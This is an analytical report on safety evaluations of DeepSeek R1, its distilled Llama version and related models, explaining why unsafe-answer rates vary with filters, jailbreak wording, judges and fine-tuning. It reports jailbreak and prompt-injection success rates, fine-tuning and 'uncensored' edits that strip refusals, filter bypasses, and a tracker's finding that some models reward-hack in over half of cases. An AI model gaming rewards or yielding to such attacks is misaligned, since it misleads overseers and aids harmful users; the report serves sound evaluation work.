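| Discrimination | 19.7 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
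| Illegal and criminal behaviour | 28.9 | 6.6 | 14.1 | 14.5 |
| Harm to people | 32.5 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| Moral and ethical issues | 16.9 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| All unsafe answers | 25.2 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| All refusals | 5.6 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

DeepSeek concludes from these figures that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, but this is true only of the filtered service, where R1's 6.6 per cent is well below Claude's figure. Without the filter, R1's 28.9 per cent is the worst result in that category of any model in the comparison, behind even GPT-4o's 22.5 per cent. The company's conclusion is therefore misleading for anyone who downloads the weights.

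The filter cut unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points but raised refusals by 21.7, so safe answers fell by about 5 points. If R1's underlying answers were alike in both runs, roughly a quarter of the answers the filter withdrew were harmless. It also misses a third of the unsafe answers, perhaps partly because it depends on a keyword match.

DeepSeek translated the questions into 50 languages to see whether R1's safety depended on English or Chinese. It scored the answers on a scale that gives a refusal most of the available points. R1 scored 85.9 per cent with the filter and 74.2 per cent without it, and did not fall below 60 per cent in any language. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.3 per cent and GPT-4o 75.2 per cent. DeepSeek describes the open version's safety as moderate.

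### A test of "R1" that ran a Llama

The widely quoted 12 per cent figure for R1 comes from *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025). The team, which overlaps with the one behind the Spanish hand-probing sessions, used its own program, ASTRAL, which writes test prompts using a language model and recent news. ASTRAL combines 14 categories of harm with six writing styles, such as slang, misspelling and role-play, and five persuasion techniques, such as citing an expert. It writes three prompts for each combination, 1,260 in total. The team balanced the set deliberately because many older test sets have plenty of prompts on some topics and hardly any on others.

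The researchers' hardware could not hold the full R1, so they ran the "70B version" in Ollama with its default settings. This model is R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which is built on Llama 3.3, and their copy was probably quantized, because the graphics card had only 48 gigabytes of memory. The temperature was 0.8, above the range that DeepSeek recommends. The paper's title and conclusions call the model simply DeepSeek-R1, and other publications have repeated the result as a finding about DeepSeek-R1.

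GPT-3.5 labelled each output safe, unsafe or unknown, and the researchers then read all those labelled unsafe or unknown. For the distilled model, they confirmed 148 of 161 unsafe labels and judged all three unknowns unsafe, which gives 151 unsafe outputs, or 11.98 per cent. For o3-mini, which OpenAI had let them try before its release, they confirmed 15 unsafe outputs, or 1.19 per cent. They did not reread the 1,096 outputs from the distilled model that GPT-3.5 had labelled safe, so its true rate may be higher. If one in twenty of those were unsafe, the rate would rise to about 16 per cent.

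OpenAI's service blocked 565 of the prompts before o3-mini could answer, and the team counted each block as safe. Of the 695 prompts that got through, o3-mini answered about 2 per cent unsafely. That is still far below 12 per cent, but OpenAI's filter had presumably removed many of the most dangerous prompts. Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that they compared OpenAI's whole system with a bare model.

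The distilled model failed most often on financial crime and theft, followed by violence, terrorism and hate speech, and least often on child abuse and sexual content. Technical language and role-play produced many more unsafe answers than slang and dialect, which together accounted for 12 of the 151. The persuasion techniques made almost no difference. The researchers found the distilled model's unsafe answers more detailed and easier to classify than o3-mini's, many of which were borderline. They give civilian gun use as an example of where a European team and one from elsewhere might disagree.

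### Newer questions and Chinese ones

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese telecommunications company China Unicom, tested the full R1 on a benchmark that follows a Chinese government standard for AI services. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* reports no harmful answers. The published percentages fit a set of about 460 questions, and no harmful answers to 460 questions would put the true rate below about 1 per cent for questions like these.

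R1 had a harm rate of zero, but it refused only 67.60 per cent of the questions, against 77.71 per cent for the best model in the comparison, and only 31.98 per cent of the questions about discrimination. Nearly a third of its answers were therefore neither refusals nor harmful by the benchmark's standard. The paper's examples make that standard hard to follow. In one, R1 proposes ways to bring about age discrimination through workplace or social culture, which many judges would call unsafe. R1 was also rather weak at recognising what the Chinese standard forbids. In multiple-choice questions that asked it to pick out risky content, it was right 71.41 per cent of the time (the paper's running text gives 71.14), against 91.13 per cent for a Qwen model.

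The BAAI FlagEval Team in Beijing tested R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update. Published test sets can leak into later models' training data, so the team had language models write new prompts in the style of HarmBench, then checked and edited them by hand. The team's *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) describes 120 plain prompts, 20 in each HarmBench category except copyright, and 96 jailbreak prompts. The judge used the StrongREJECT rubric, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model refused.

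R1-0528 scored 30.0 per cent on the plain prompts and 39.6 per cent on the jailbreak prompts, where a higher score means more harmful help. Scores varied widely by category: 75 per cent on cybercrime, 40 on chemical and biological topics, 5 on illegal activity and zero on harassment. Each category has 20 prompts, so a single answer changes its score by five points. The set contains no copyright requests, so R1's weakness with song lyrics did not affect these results.

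FlagEval's results only partly support its team's warning that open-weight reasoning models may be more vulnerable than others. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored between 1.7 and 2.5 per cent on the plain prompts, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and zero on the jailbreaks. Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 7.5 and 2.1 per cent. xAI's closed Grok-3-mini did worse than R1 on both, with 50.0 and 76.0 per cent. The team also used another model to analyse R1's written reasoning. The reasoning mentioned the sensitivity of the request in every case, but nearly a third of the final answers still contained enough detail to help someone planning harm.

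### The US government's test and the vendors' scans

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

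TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives slightly different figures, 95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 per cent for the American models. It adds that CAISI ran the models from weights on its own machines rather than through the companies' services. This can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4. Testers can reach those two only through their makers' services, which may include filters. Including gpt-oss makes the comparison fairer because its weights are also public.

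NIST's announcement has a political purpose. The US commerce secretary declares in it that "American AI dominates", and the evaluation responds to a presidential order to study Chinese models. There is some reason to be wary of the framing, but the measured gap is consistent with the Beijing team's results. On FlagEval's jailbreak prompts, R1-0528 scored 39.6 per cent, while GPT-5 scored zero in three of its four reasoning settings and 1.0 per cent in the other.

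CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. It also cautions that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards withstand jailbreak prompts.

Security companies also produced many scans of R1, but these deserve little weight. Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) said that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to create harmful output. That could mean 11 per cent against 1, or 88 against 8, and the headline summary gives neither rate. Enkrypt also had a commercial interest, since it promoted its own "safety-aligned" version of R1. Promptfoo's *DeepSeek R1 Security Report* (2025) dates R1's release to March 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, a small error that suggests nobody checked the page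 closely. Promptfoo has published a similar report on Llama 3.3, which calls for the same caution. Such scans can point to categories worth testing, but a buyer who wants to know how often a model fails needs the prompts, the settings and the counts.

### Why one model's scores run from zero to 100 per cent

The table puts the main R1 results in order. Where the source gave a safety score, the last column shows its complement.

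| Test | Model that ran | Requests | External filter | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | full R1 | about 460 risky questions in Chinese | not stated | 0% |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, in-house | full R1 | 1,120 plain questions | on | 8.5% |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, HarmBench | full R1 | HarmBench | on | 10.7% |
| Arrieta and colleagues | distilled 70B | 1,260 prompts in varied styles | none | 12.0% |
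| *DeepSeek-R1*, in-house | full R1 | 1,120 plain questions | off | 25.2% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | R1-0528 | 120 plain prompts | varied by host | 30.0% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | R1-0528 | 96 jailbreak prompts | varied by host | 39.6% |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, HarmBench | full R1 | HarmBench | off | 65.0% |
| NIST | R1-0528 | malicious requests with a jailbreak | none | 94% |
| Cisco | R1, host not stated | 50 from HarmBench, automated attack | not stated | 100% |

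Chance accounts for little of the spread between these tests, which used different methods. Sampling error alone would put the distilled model's rate between about 10 and 14 per cent on ASTRAL's prompts, and the full R1's between about 23 and 28 per cent on DeepSeek's.

Jailbreaking appears to make the largest difference to the results. The two highest figures both come from tests that used a jailbreak, and Cisco's test allowed repeated attempts. The same effect appears within DeepSeek's report, where R1's unsafe rate on the in-house questions rose from 25.2 to 85.9 per cent when the testers added jailbreak instructions. FlagEval found a much smaller rise, from 30.0 to 39.6 per cent. Some sets of jailbreak prompts are far weaker than others, so an unsafe rate under jailbreak applies only to the attack tested.

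The choice of requests matters almost as much. R1 got 97.5 per cent of the possible score on Simple Safety Tests, a public set of blunt questions about topics such as scams and self-harm, but only 35.0 per cent on HarmBench without the filter. Many of HarmBench's requests are specific enough that a model cannot easily give a vague, harmless answer, whereas ASTRAL's prompts often refer to recent news and leave room for a general reply. One is a question about how technology companies have been unlawfully tracking children. A newspaper could answer it at length without harming anyone, but the ASTRAL team published a response to it as an example of an unsafe output.

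The filter is the only factor in the table that a single study varied while keeping the questions and the judge the same. It cut R1's unsafe rate by about two thirds on DeepSeek's in-house questions and by more on HarmBench. Comparing R1's filtered score with another model's unfiltered one, or the reverse, as ASTRAL's researchers had to do with o3-mini, therefore mixes the filter's effect with differences between the models. *FORTRESS* (2025), which introduces a set of prompts about national security and public safety, also distinguishes training a model to refuse from adding filters around it. Some users can still get past a filter, as the Spanish testers found on DeepSeek's own website.

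Different judges also mark the same answer differently. GPT-3.5 judged the ASTRAL outputs, GPT-4o judged DeepSeek's, and Cisco relied on refusal detection with human checks. DeepSeek replaced HarmBench's original judge, which it found unreliable. When it scored only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, the unfiltered HarmBench score rose from 35.0 to 58.0.

In the table, "R1" refers to three different models. The distilled one, whose parent model Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, produced unsafe answers at about half the rate that DeepSeek's test found for the full R1. This is consistent with some of Meta's safety training surviving, but the two tests also used different prompts and judges, so comparing the rates can't show whether it did.

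Nobody can tell how much of the 88-point gap between ASTRAL's result and Cisco's comes from each cause, because the two tests differ in all of them. Readers can still pick the test that most resembles their intended use. Someone who runs a distilled copy at home and asks ordinary, plainly worded questions is closest to the ASTRAL set-up. The Cisco and NIST figures are more relevant to a company that plans to deploy the full R1 to hostile users without a filter.

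### The trackers of late 2026

By late 2026, independent organizations had begun testing many models with the same procedure, which removes some of these discrepancies. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index on 1 December 2026 and described it in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines five sets of prompts. The company adapted four from public tests, including *FORTRESS*, and developed the fifth to test whether models still refuse when prompts use common adversarial techniques.

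Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers and tests proprietary models through their makers' services. This is meant to imitate what a motivated person could do, since they could leave the filter off a downloaded model but could not remove one from a hosted service. The rule is sensible for measuring practical risk, but an open model may rank below a closed one because it runs without a filter, even if the two models were trained equally well. The index also ranks open-weight models separately, which avoids this problem.

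A model earns credit on the index for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on refusals. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come top. ADL left gpt-oss-20b out of most of its results because of this problem. For now the company limits the index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with chemical weapons or the abuse of children, and leaves out bias, manipulation and other subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgment. Its scores will therefore be of little use for showing how models handle the graphic fiction or harsh political essays that home testers often post.

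Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a Frontier Hazard Tracker covering 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica, which drew on TechCrunch's reporting, the tracker's main finding is that open-weight models are more vulnerable to manipulation. Most of the benchmarks test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and do not measure unsafe text. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent processes. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

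These appear to be the rates at which at least one of 15 attacks succeeded. If every attack had the same, independent chance of working, 94.3 per cent within 15 attacks would mean about 17 per cent for each one, and 2.3 per cent would mean about 0.15 per cent. The gap between the two models is still very large, but a reader who took 94.3 per cent for the success rate of a single attack would wrongly think that almost every attack on the NVIDIA model works.

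The division between open and closed models is less clear in Gray Swan's results on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Open-weight models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 50.9 and 62.8 per cent of cases. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. This is more relevant to testing for unsafe text, but iAfrica gives no figures for it.

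## Same prompts, different training: comparisons of related models

When two unrelated models score differently on the same test, the cause could be their size, pretraining data, safety training or anything else their developers did differently. Comparing related models narrows this down. If a researcher tests both with the same prompts, settings and judge, any difference beyond chance should come from the training they do not share. Ideally, one model is a copy of the other with a single known change. Few pairs of published models come close to this, so a comparison's value depends on what else differs within the pair.

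### How training can lead to an unsafe answer

A model can give working directions for something dangerous only if it learned them in training, most likely during pretraining on trillions of tokens of text. Whether it gives them to a user depends on later training. The safety training may have been too weak to teach the model to refuse, or it may have worked until further training, by the developer or someone else, undid it. The output can look the same in both cases.

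Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, deliberately created each of these situations. They trained several copies of the pretrained Llama 2 7B, an older and smaller Meta model, to follow instructions using 52,000 ordinary conversations. They added a different number of safety examples to each copy's training data, pairing harmful requests with replies from Meta's own safety-trained chat model. They tested the copies on harmful requests, trained each one further on Alpaca, a public collection of harmless instructions and answers, and then tested them again.

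| Safety examples | Harmful answers at first | Harmful answers after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| none | 63.33% | 55.33% |
| 1,000, chosen at random | 21.67% | 56.33% |
| 5,000, chosen at random | 6.67% | 41.33% |
| about 7,700 (all) | 3.33% | 32.33% |

The copy trained without safety examples gave harmful answers to most of the requests. Its instruction data was general conversation, so the substance of those answers presumably came from pretraining. Safety training was weak with 1,000 examples and strong with all 7,700. Further training on harmless data then raised the rate of harmful answers about tenfold in the copy trained on all 7,700.

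The models in the top two rows end within a percentage point of each other. Hsiung and colleagues know which of the two had safety training only because they trained both. Someone who received one of them after the Alpaca stage and measured a rate of about 56 per cent could not tell whether it had never had safety training or had lost the effect of the little it had.

### Llama 3.3 and its distilled version

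DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Meta's safety-trained Llama 3.3 further on R1's outputs, so comparing the two models can show how much of Meta's safety training survived. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran both through the same tests, along with DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and used GPT-4o as the judge for most of them. They report some results as safety rates and others as attack success rates, but the table gives every result as the percentage of unsafe outcomes, so a higher number is always worse.

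| Test | Items | Llama 3.3 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench: requests that break laws or company policies | 5,694 | 47.1 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 48.4 |
| MITRE: help with cyberattacks | 377 | 72.9 | 77.7 | 85.4 | 92.6 |
| Code interpreter: running malicious code | 500 | 29.6 | 56.8 | 17.8 | 50.4 |
| Phishing conversations with a simulated victim | 200 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
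| Jailbreak prompts | 810 | 82.1 | 74.6 | 84.6 | 73.9 |
| Prompt injection | 251 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 34.3 | 40.2 |

The distilled model did worse than Llama 3.3 on five of the six tests. Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation lowered safety "consistently", but their own jailbreak result contradicts this. The distilled model gave in to 74.6 per cent of the jailbreak prompts and Llama 3.3 to 82.1 per cent, a gap too large to put down to chance with 810 prompts. (Another table in the paper implies about 71 per cent for the distilled model, which would widen the gap.)

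The distilled model did worse than its parent, Llama 3.3, on five tests, but some of these results are stronger evidence than others. On the code interpreter test, its unsafe rate was nearly double its parent's. The cyberattack gap is 18 answers out of 377, and chance alone would produce a gap that size about one time in eight. In the phishing test, Llama 3.3 held back in only eight of 200 conversations and the distilled model in none, so the parent showed little caution to begin with. The whole gap on prompt injection comes from attacks in the user's own message, which succeeded about twice as often against the distilled model. The two models' rates were identical when the instructions were hidden in other material.

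Even within AIR-Bench, which model is safer depends on the subject. Llama 3.3 was more than 20 percentage points safer than the distilled model on security risks and operational misuse, but 11 points less safe on hate and toxicity. A home tester who tried only hateful prompts might conclude that DeepSeek's training had made Llama safer. On 250 harmless questions that sound alarming, the distilled model wholly or partly refused 13, slightly more than the 8 Llama 3.3 refused. Its extra unsafe answers therefore do not come from a general reluctance to refuse.

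The parent model's failure rate matters as much as the difference between the two models. Llama 3.3 failed on 47 per cent of the AIR-Bench prompts, and DeepSeek's training added about seven points. Someone who gets an unsafe answer to this kind of prompt from the distilled model has a good chance of getting one from Llama 3.3 too.

Both models have the same size, design and pretraining, which makes this a better comparison than most, but DeepSeek's further training changed several things at once. It taught the model to write out its reasoning before answering, trained it on 800,000 samples from R1, including any cautious or incautious answers among them, and made its answers longer and more structured. In three of the tests, including AIR-Bench, the judge counts an answer as safe only if it contains nothing that helps the malicious request, so a longer answer can more easily fail. The percentages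 above cover only final answers, although Zhou and colleagues also scored the reasoning text.

Unsafe answers may also do more harm when they are longer. On AIR-Bench questions that both models answered unsafely, two reward models rated the distilled model's answers as more helpful to the malicious request. In the phishing test, an automated grader gave the distilled model 1.96 out of 5 for social engineering skill and Llama 3.3 1.61. The grader was Llama 3.3 itself, which is a reason not to rely on the difference.

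Zhou and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's training inadvertently degraded Meta's safety training. The figures fit that explanation, but the comparison cannot show whether the cause was learning to reason or any large amount of further training. To find out, researchers would have to train another copy of Llama 3.3 on a similar quantity of ordinary answers without reasoning and run the same tests.

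### DeepSeek's R1 and V3

V3 is DeepSeek's general chat model, and researchers often treat it as R1 without the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on 200 HarmBench requests, none from the copyright category. Meta's Llama Guard, used as the judge, flagged 30.0 per cent of R1's answers as harmful and 18.0 per cent of V3's.

The percentages for each category correspond to these counts:

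| HarmBench category | Requests | R1 harmful | V3 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 13 | 1 |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 17 | 14 |
| Harassment | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Illegal activity | 58 | 7 | 2 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 20 | 17 |
| General harm | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 36 |

R1 gave 24 more harmful answers than V3, and half of that difference came from requests on chemical and biological topics. Without that category, R1 failed on 47 of 172 requests and V3 on 35, a difference that could well be due to chance. The evidence that R1 is less safe than V3 is therefore strong for chemical and biological topics but weak for the rest. The gap between the models also shrank when the researchers used R1 to write jailbreak versions of the requests. R1 gave harmful answers to 72.5 per cent of these and V3 to 66.0 per cent.

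Zhou and colleagues found a different pattern with the same two models. On AIR-Bench, R1 was safer, with 48.4 per cent unsafe answers against V3's 61.2, and it also held up better against their jailbreak prompts. On the code interpreter test, R1 did far worse, at 50.4 per cent against V3's 17.8. Whether R1 is less safe than V3 therefore depends on the subject and the task.

R1 and V3 are also less closely related than they appear. Marjanović and colleagues explain that DeepSeek restarted the last stages of R1's training from V3-Base, the pretrained model, rather than from the finished V3. R1 was trained on about 600,000 samples with reasoning and 200,000 without, followed by reinforcement learning that included the safety reward, while V3 went through its own instruction tuning. A difference between them therefore reflects everything DeepSeek did to each after pretraining, including how much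 safety training it gave them. Marjanović and colleagues cautiously write that their result raises questions about how reasoning training affects safety. Answering those questions would require a version of R1 that differed only in its reasoning training.

### One dataset, five random seeds

Researchers who train the related models themselves can control differences that they can't control when comparing published pairs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) did this at the National Research Council Canada in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, using two small models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral's 7B v0.3. They trained each on two popular collections of harmless questions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly, cut to 14,624 pairs each and cleared of anything related to safety. Each run passed through the data five times, and the team saved a copy of the model after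 every pass.

They also repeated every run five times with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, while keeping the data, settings and starting model the same. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. The judge was a Mistral model that the benchmark's creators had trained on human labels. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that the tested model fulfilled.

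Further training raised the score substantially for both models on both datasets, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes through Dolly scored either 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed. The difference is about 40 requests out of 440, between models that differ only in a seed that developers would not think to report. Some of the gap may come from random sampling of the outputs, since the team ran this test at a temperature of 0.7. Scores also varied when they tested a single model five times, and they varied more after the extra training than before it.

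Each model in a published pair comes from one training run. The seven-point gap between Llama 3.3 and its distilled version on AIR-Bench is smaller than this nine-point gap between seeds. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 samples may vary less between seeds than a tiny one, and the 27-point code interpreter gap is far larger than any Fraser and colleagues saw from the seed alone. Still, one training run per model is weak evidence for ranking two training methods.

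Their most informative experiment is a control. The team had the original Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then trained it on those answers in the same way as before, again with five seeds. This model lost much less safety than the ones trained on the datasets' original answers. After one pass through its own Dolly answers it was slightly safer than before training, but by the end it was somewhat less safe. The quantization, training method and number of steps were the same in both versions, so they cannot account for most of the damage. Fraser and colleagues attribute it to how new the content or format was to the model. A model already tends to write answers like its own, so training on them probably changes its parameters less.

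The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to "Llama-3.2-1B" and "Mistral-7B-v0.3", and Meta and Mistral put "Instruct" in the names of their instruction-tuned releases. If the team used the plain pretrained versions, those models had little or no safety training to lose. A pretrained model may fail to fulfil a harmful request simply because it continues the text instead of answering. Training on Alpaca or Dolly would then teach it to answer questions in general, including harmful ones, and the score would rise without the model losing any tendency to refuse. The control result would also fit this explanation, since a model learns little about answering from its own poor answers. The variation between seeds, which is the paper's firmest finding, would hold in either case.

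The team also trained a closed model, GPT-4o-mini, on the two datasets through OpenAI's paid training service. Its harmfulness score fell below the original model's. Fraser and colleagues infer that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after training. Partway through the test, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, probably because of the benchmark's questions. Someone who trains a downloaded model does so without a company adding safeguards or monitoring use.

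### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Ordinary instruction datasets contain almost no refusals, but that alone doesn't explain why training on recipes and summaries would make a model more willing to help with a crime. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) offers an explanation based on how training changes the model's responses, not on whether the data are harmful.

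Safety-trained models refuse some harmless requests because the wording resembles something dangerous. Training on helpful answers to such requests teaches the model to answer where it used to refuse. The researchers suggest that the model may generalize this habit to harmful requests. They tested the idea on safety-trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using training data that a screening model had classified as harmless.

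The carry-over to harmful requests happened only when the original model often refused the harmless training prompts and the prompts had no superficial pattern that it could learn as a narrow exception. In one comparison, the original model refused 91 per cent of the prompts in one set and 94 per cent in another. After training on the first set, the model failed to refuse 69 per cent of harmful requests. After training on the second, which had a pattern that the model could learn to discount, it failed to refuse only 5 per cent. The researchers ran each condition once, so only differences this large are strong evidence. Ordinary harmless data weakened refusals comparatively little in their tests.

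Checking this explanation for R1-Distill-Llama-70B would involve counting how many of the 800,000 samples answer harmless questions that Llama 3.3 would have refused. DeepSeek has not published the samples, so outsiders cannot do this.

Other researchers stress the similarity between the safety data and the later data. When Hsiung and colleagues chose the 5,000 safety examples that most resembled Alpaca, the model's rate of harmful answers rose to 44.67 per cent after the Alpaca stage, compared with 39.67 per cent for the 5,000 least similar examples. Making safety examples 3 per cent of the later training data partly remedied the problem, cutting the fully protected model's rate after Alpaca from 32.33 to 21.67 per cent. In a third account, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained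 on 5,000 Dolly examples. The parameters drifted steadily in the direction that training on harmful examples would have taken them. Safety declined slowly at first and then collapsed, so some harmless training may have little visible effect before further training quickly makes a model unsafe.

These explanations are compatible with one another, and each has support only from models much smaller than Llama 3.3.

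### Copies altered to remove refusals

Some people deliberately weaken a model's safety training and publish the modified version, often with a label such as "uncensored". They may train the model further on examples of compliance with harmful requests, edit the parameters that produce refusals, or merge several such models. These changes to the parameters are lasting, so users do not need a jailbreak prompt.

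*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) counted 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face, up to September 2025, whose names, tags or descriptions matched search terms for uncensored models. The terms included "roleplay", so the count probably includes some models that nobody altered to remove refusals. More than 4,300 of the repositories were variants of Llama, and more than half of the total held files in GGUF, the format used by popular programs for running models at home.

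The study tested only 20 of the altered models, together with five originals, on 50 unsafe prompts, nearly all of them plain requests. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0 per cent of the prompts and the originals with 19.2 per cent. GPT-5 judged the responses and agreed almost perfectly with the study's own hand labels on a sample of 300. The altered models complied far more often, but they come from several families and sizes, and most have no parent among the five originals, so the averages do not measure how much the alteration changed any particular model.

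The original models also differed from one another. DeepSeek's unaltered R1-Distill-Qwen-14B complied with 39 per cent of the unsafe prompts, while the other four averaged about 14 per cent. The forum user ran this model in early 2025 and found very few guardrails. The released version's compliance rate can explain that finding even if nobody had tampered with the user's copy.

Tech Against Terrorism, whose pilot test sent each prompt once, provides a comparison of more closely matched models. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the group has since tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make. The group's score out of 100 measures how consistently a model refuses, with more weight on more serious subjects. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, and an altered copy of it scored about 3.

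The alteration is meant to reduce refusals, not to teach the model about attacks. If it worked as intended, most of what the altered copy wrote drew on material already in Meta's weights, and the original model's 97 shows that Meta's safety training had held that material back. The benchmark measures whether a model supplies the requested help, not whether anyone could use it, so a compliant list of tactics may be useless. Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite told CBS News that an altered model should not be equated with a harmful one, because refusals also block legitimate work such as investigating a cyberattack.

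### What a tester can infer from one model

Someone testing a single model at home cannot tell from an unsafe output whether the safety training was weak or later training damaged it. A refusal also doesn't show that the model lacks the unsafe material, because results from the altered Llama 3.1 8B suggest that a model can refuse almost everything while the material stays in its weights.

Knowing where a copy came from can answer part of the question without testing. If the download page describes the model as uncensored, an unsafe answer is not evidence of how well Meta or DeepSeek trained the original. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was built from a plain pretrained model, so it had no safety training from Meta to lose. Asking what DeepSeek's training removed makes sense only for R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was built from a safety-trained model.

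To check whether distillation caused the unsafe answers, the tester has to download the parent model, quantize both models in the same way and send them the same prompts. If the parent gives similar answers, distillation is probably not the cause. If the parent refuses consistently and the distilled model does not, DeepSeek's training probably caused the difference, but the comparison will not show which part of the training was responsible.

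Smaller gaps between models take more prompts to detect. A tester would need roughly 800 prompts per model to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference that Zhou and colleagues measured on AIR-Bench (47.1 against 54.0 per cent). The code interpreter gap would take about 50 per model, and a handful would usually be enough to tell Llama 3.1 8B from its altered copy.

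## Same model, different prompts and settings

Comparing Llama 3.3 with R1-Distill-Llama-70B keeps the prompts fixed and changes the training. The reverse experiment keeps the weights fixed and changes the wording of the request, the system prompt, the chat template, the temperature or the length of the conversation. If the unsafe rate changes by more than chance would explain, a difference in training cannot be the cause, because both runs used the same trained model. Quantization is a borderline case because rounding changes the weights slightly without further training.

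Open-weight models suit this experiment because nobody can swap the weights between runs. Home testers may also change several of these things at once by accident when they update a chat program, download a smaller copy of the model or continue an old conversation, and notice only that the answers are different.

### Two models and two wordings

DeepSeek varied the model and the wording in the same study. The company collected 2,232 jailbreak instructions, attached them at random to questions from its in-house safety test, and compared the answers with those to the plain questions. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these percentages of unsafe answers without the external filter:

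| | Plain questions | Jailbreak wording | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 | +18.8 |
| R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 | +60.7 |
| Gap between the models | 7.6 | 49.5 | |

The unsafe rate rises by 68.3 points from V3 with plain questions to R1 with jailbreak wording, but the share of that rise attributed to training depends on whether the model or the wording changes first. If the model changes first, the switch from V3 to R1 adds 7.6 points and the jailbreak wording adds 60.7, so training accounts for 11 per cent of the rise. If the wording changes first, it adds 18.8 points and the switch to R1 adds 49.5, so training accounts for 72 per cent. Both calculations are correct and use the same four numbers.

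The two calculations disagree because R1's training and the jailbreak wording have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Training alone adds 7.6 points and the wording alone adds 18.8, which would take V3's 17.6 per cent to 44.0, but the measured rate is 41.9 points higher than that. This surplus, called an interaction, appears only when both changes are present, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. Averaging the two calculations would attribute about 42 per cent of the rise to training, but that figure comes from splitting the interaction equally between the two changes.

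R1's odds of giving an unsafe answer are 1.6 times V3's on plain questions and more than ten times V3's with jailbreak wording, so the gap widens in odds as well as in percentage points. A tester who used only plain questions would find the two models fairly similar and miss how much worse R1 does with jailbreak wording. The same jailbreak instructions narrowed the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers was 8.2 percentage points higher on plain questions but only 0.7 points higher with jailbreak wording.

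GPT-4o judged the answers in both runs, but DeepSeek rewrote the judge's instructions for the jailbreak run to emphasise detecting manipulation. Some of the rise from plain to jailbreak wording may therefore come from the new judging instructions. These applied to both models, so they are a less likely explanation for the 49.5-point gap between them, unless the judge errs more often on one model's answers. DeepSeek attached the jailbreak instructions at random, so 85.9 per cent is an average over strong and weak ones.

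The size of the interaction also depends on this collection of jailbreaks. Marjanović and colleagues found that the gap between R1 and V3 shrank from 12 points to 6.5 when they switched to jailbreak wording. R1 was more vulnerable than V3 to the jailbreaks in DeepSeek's collection, but it was safer than V3 by almost 11 points on the ones Zhou and colleagues used.

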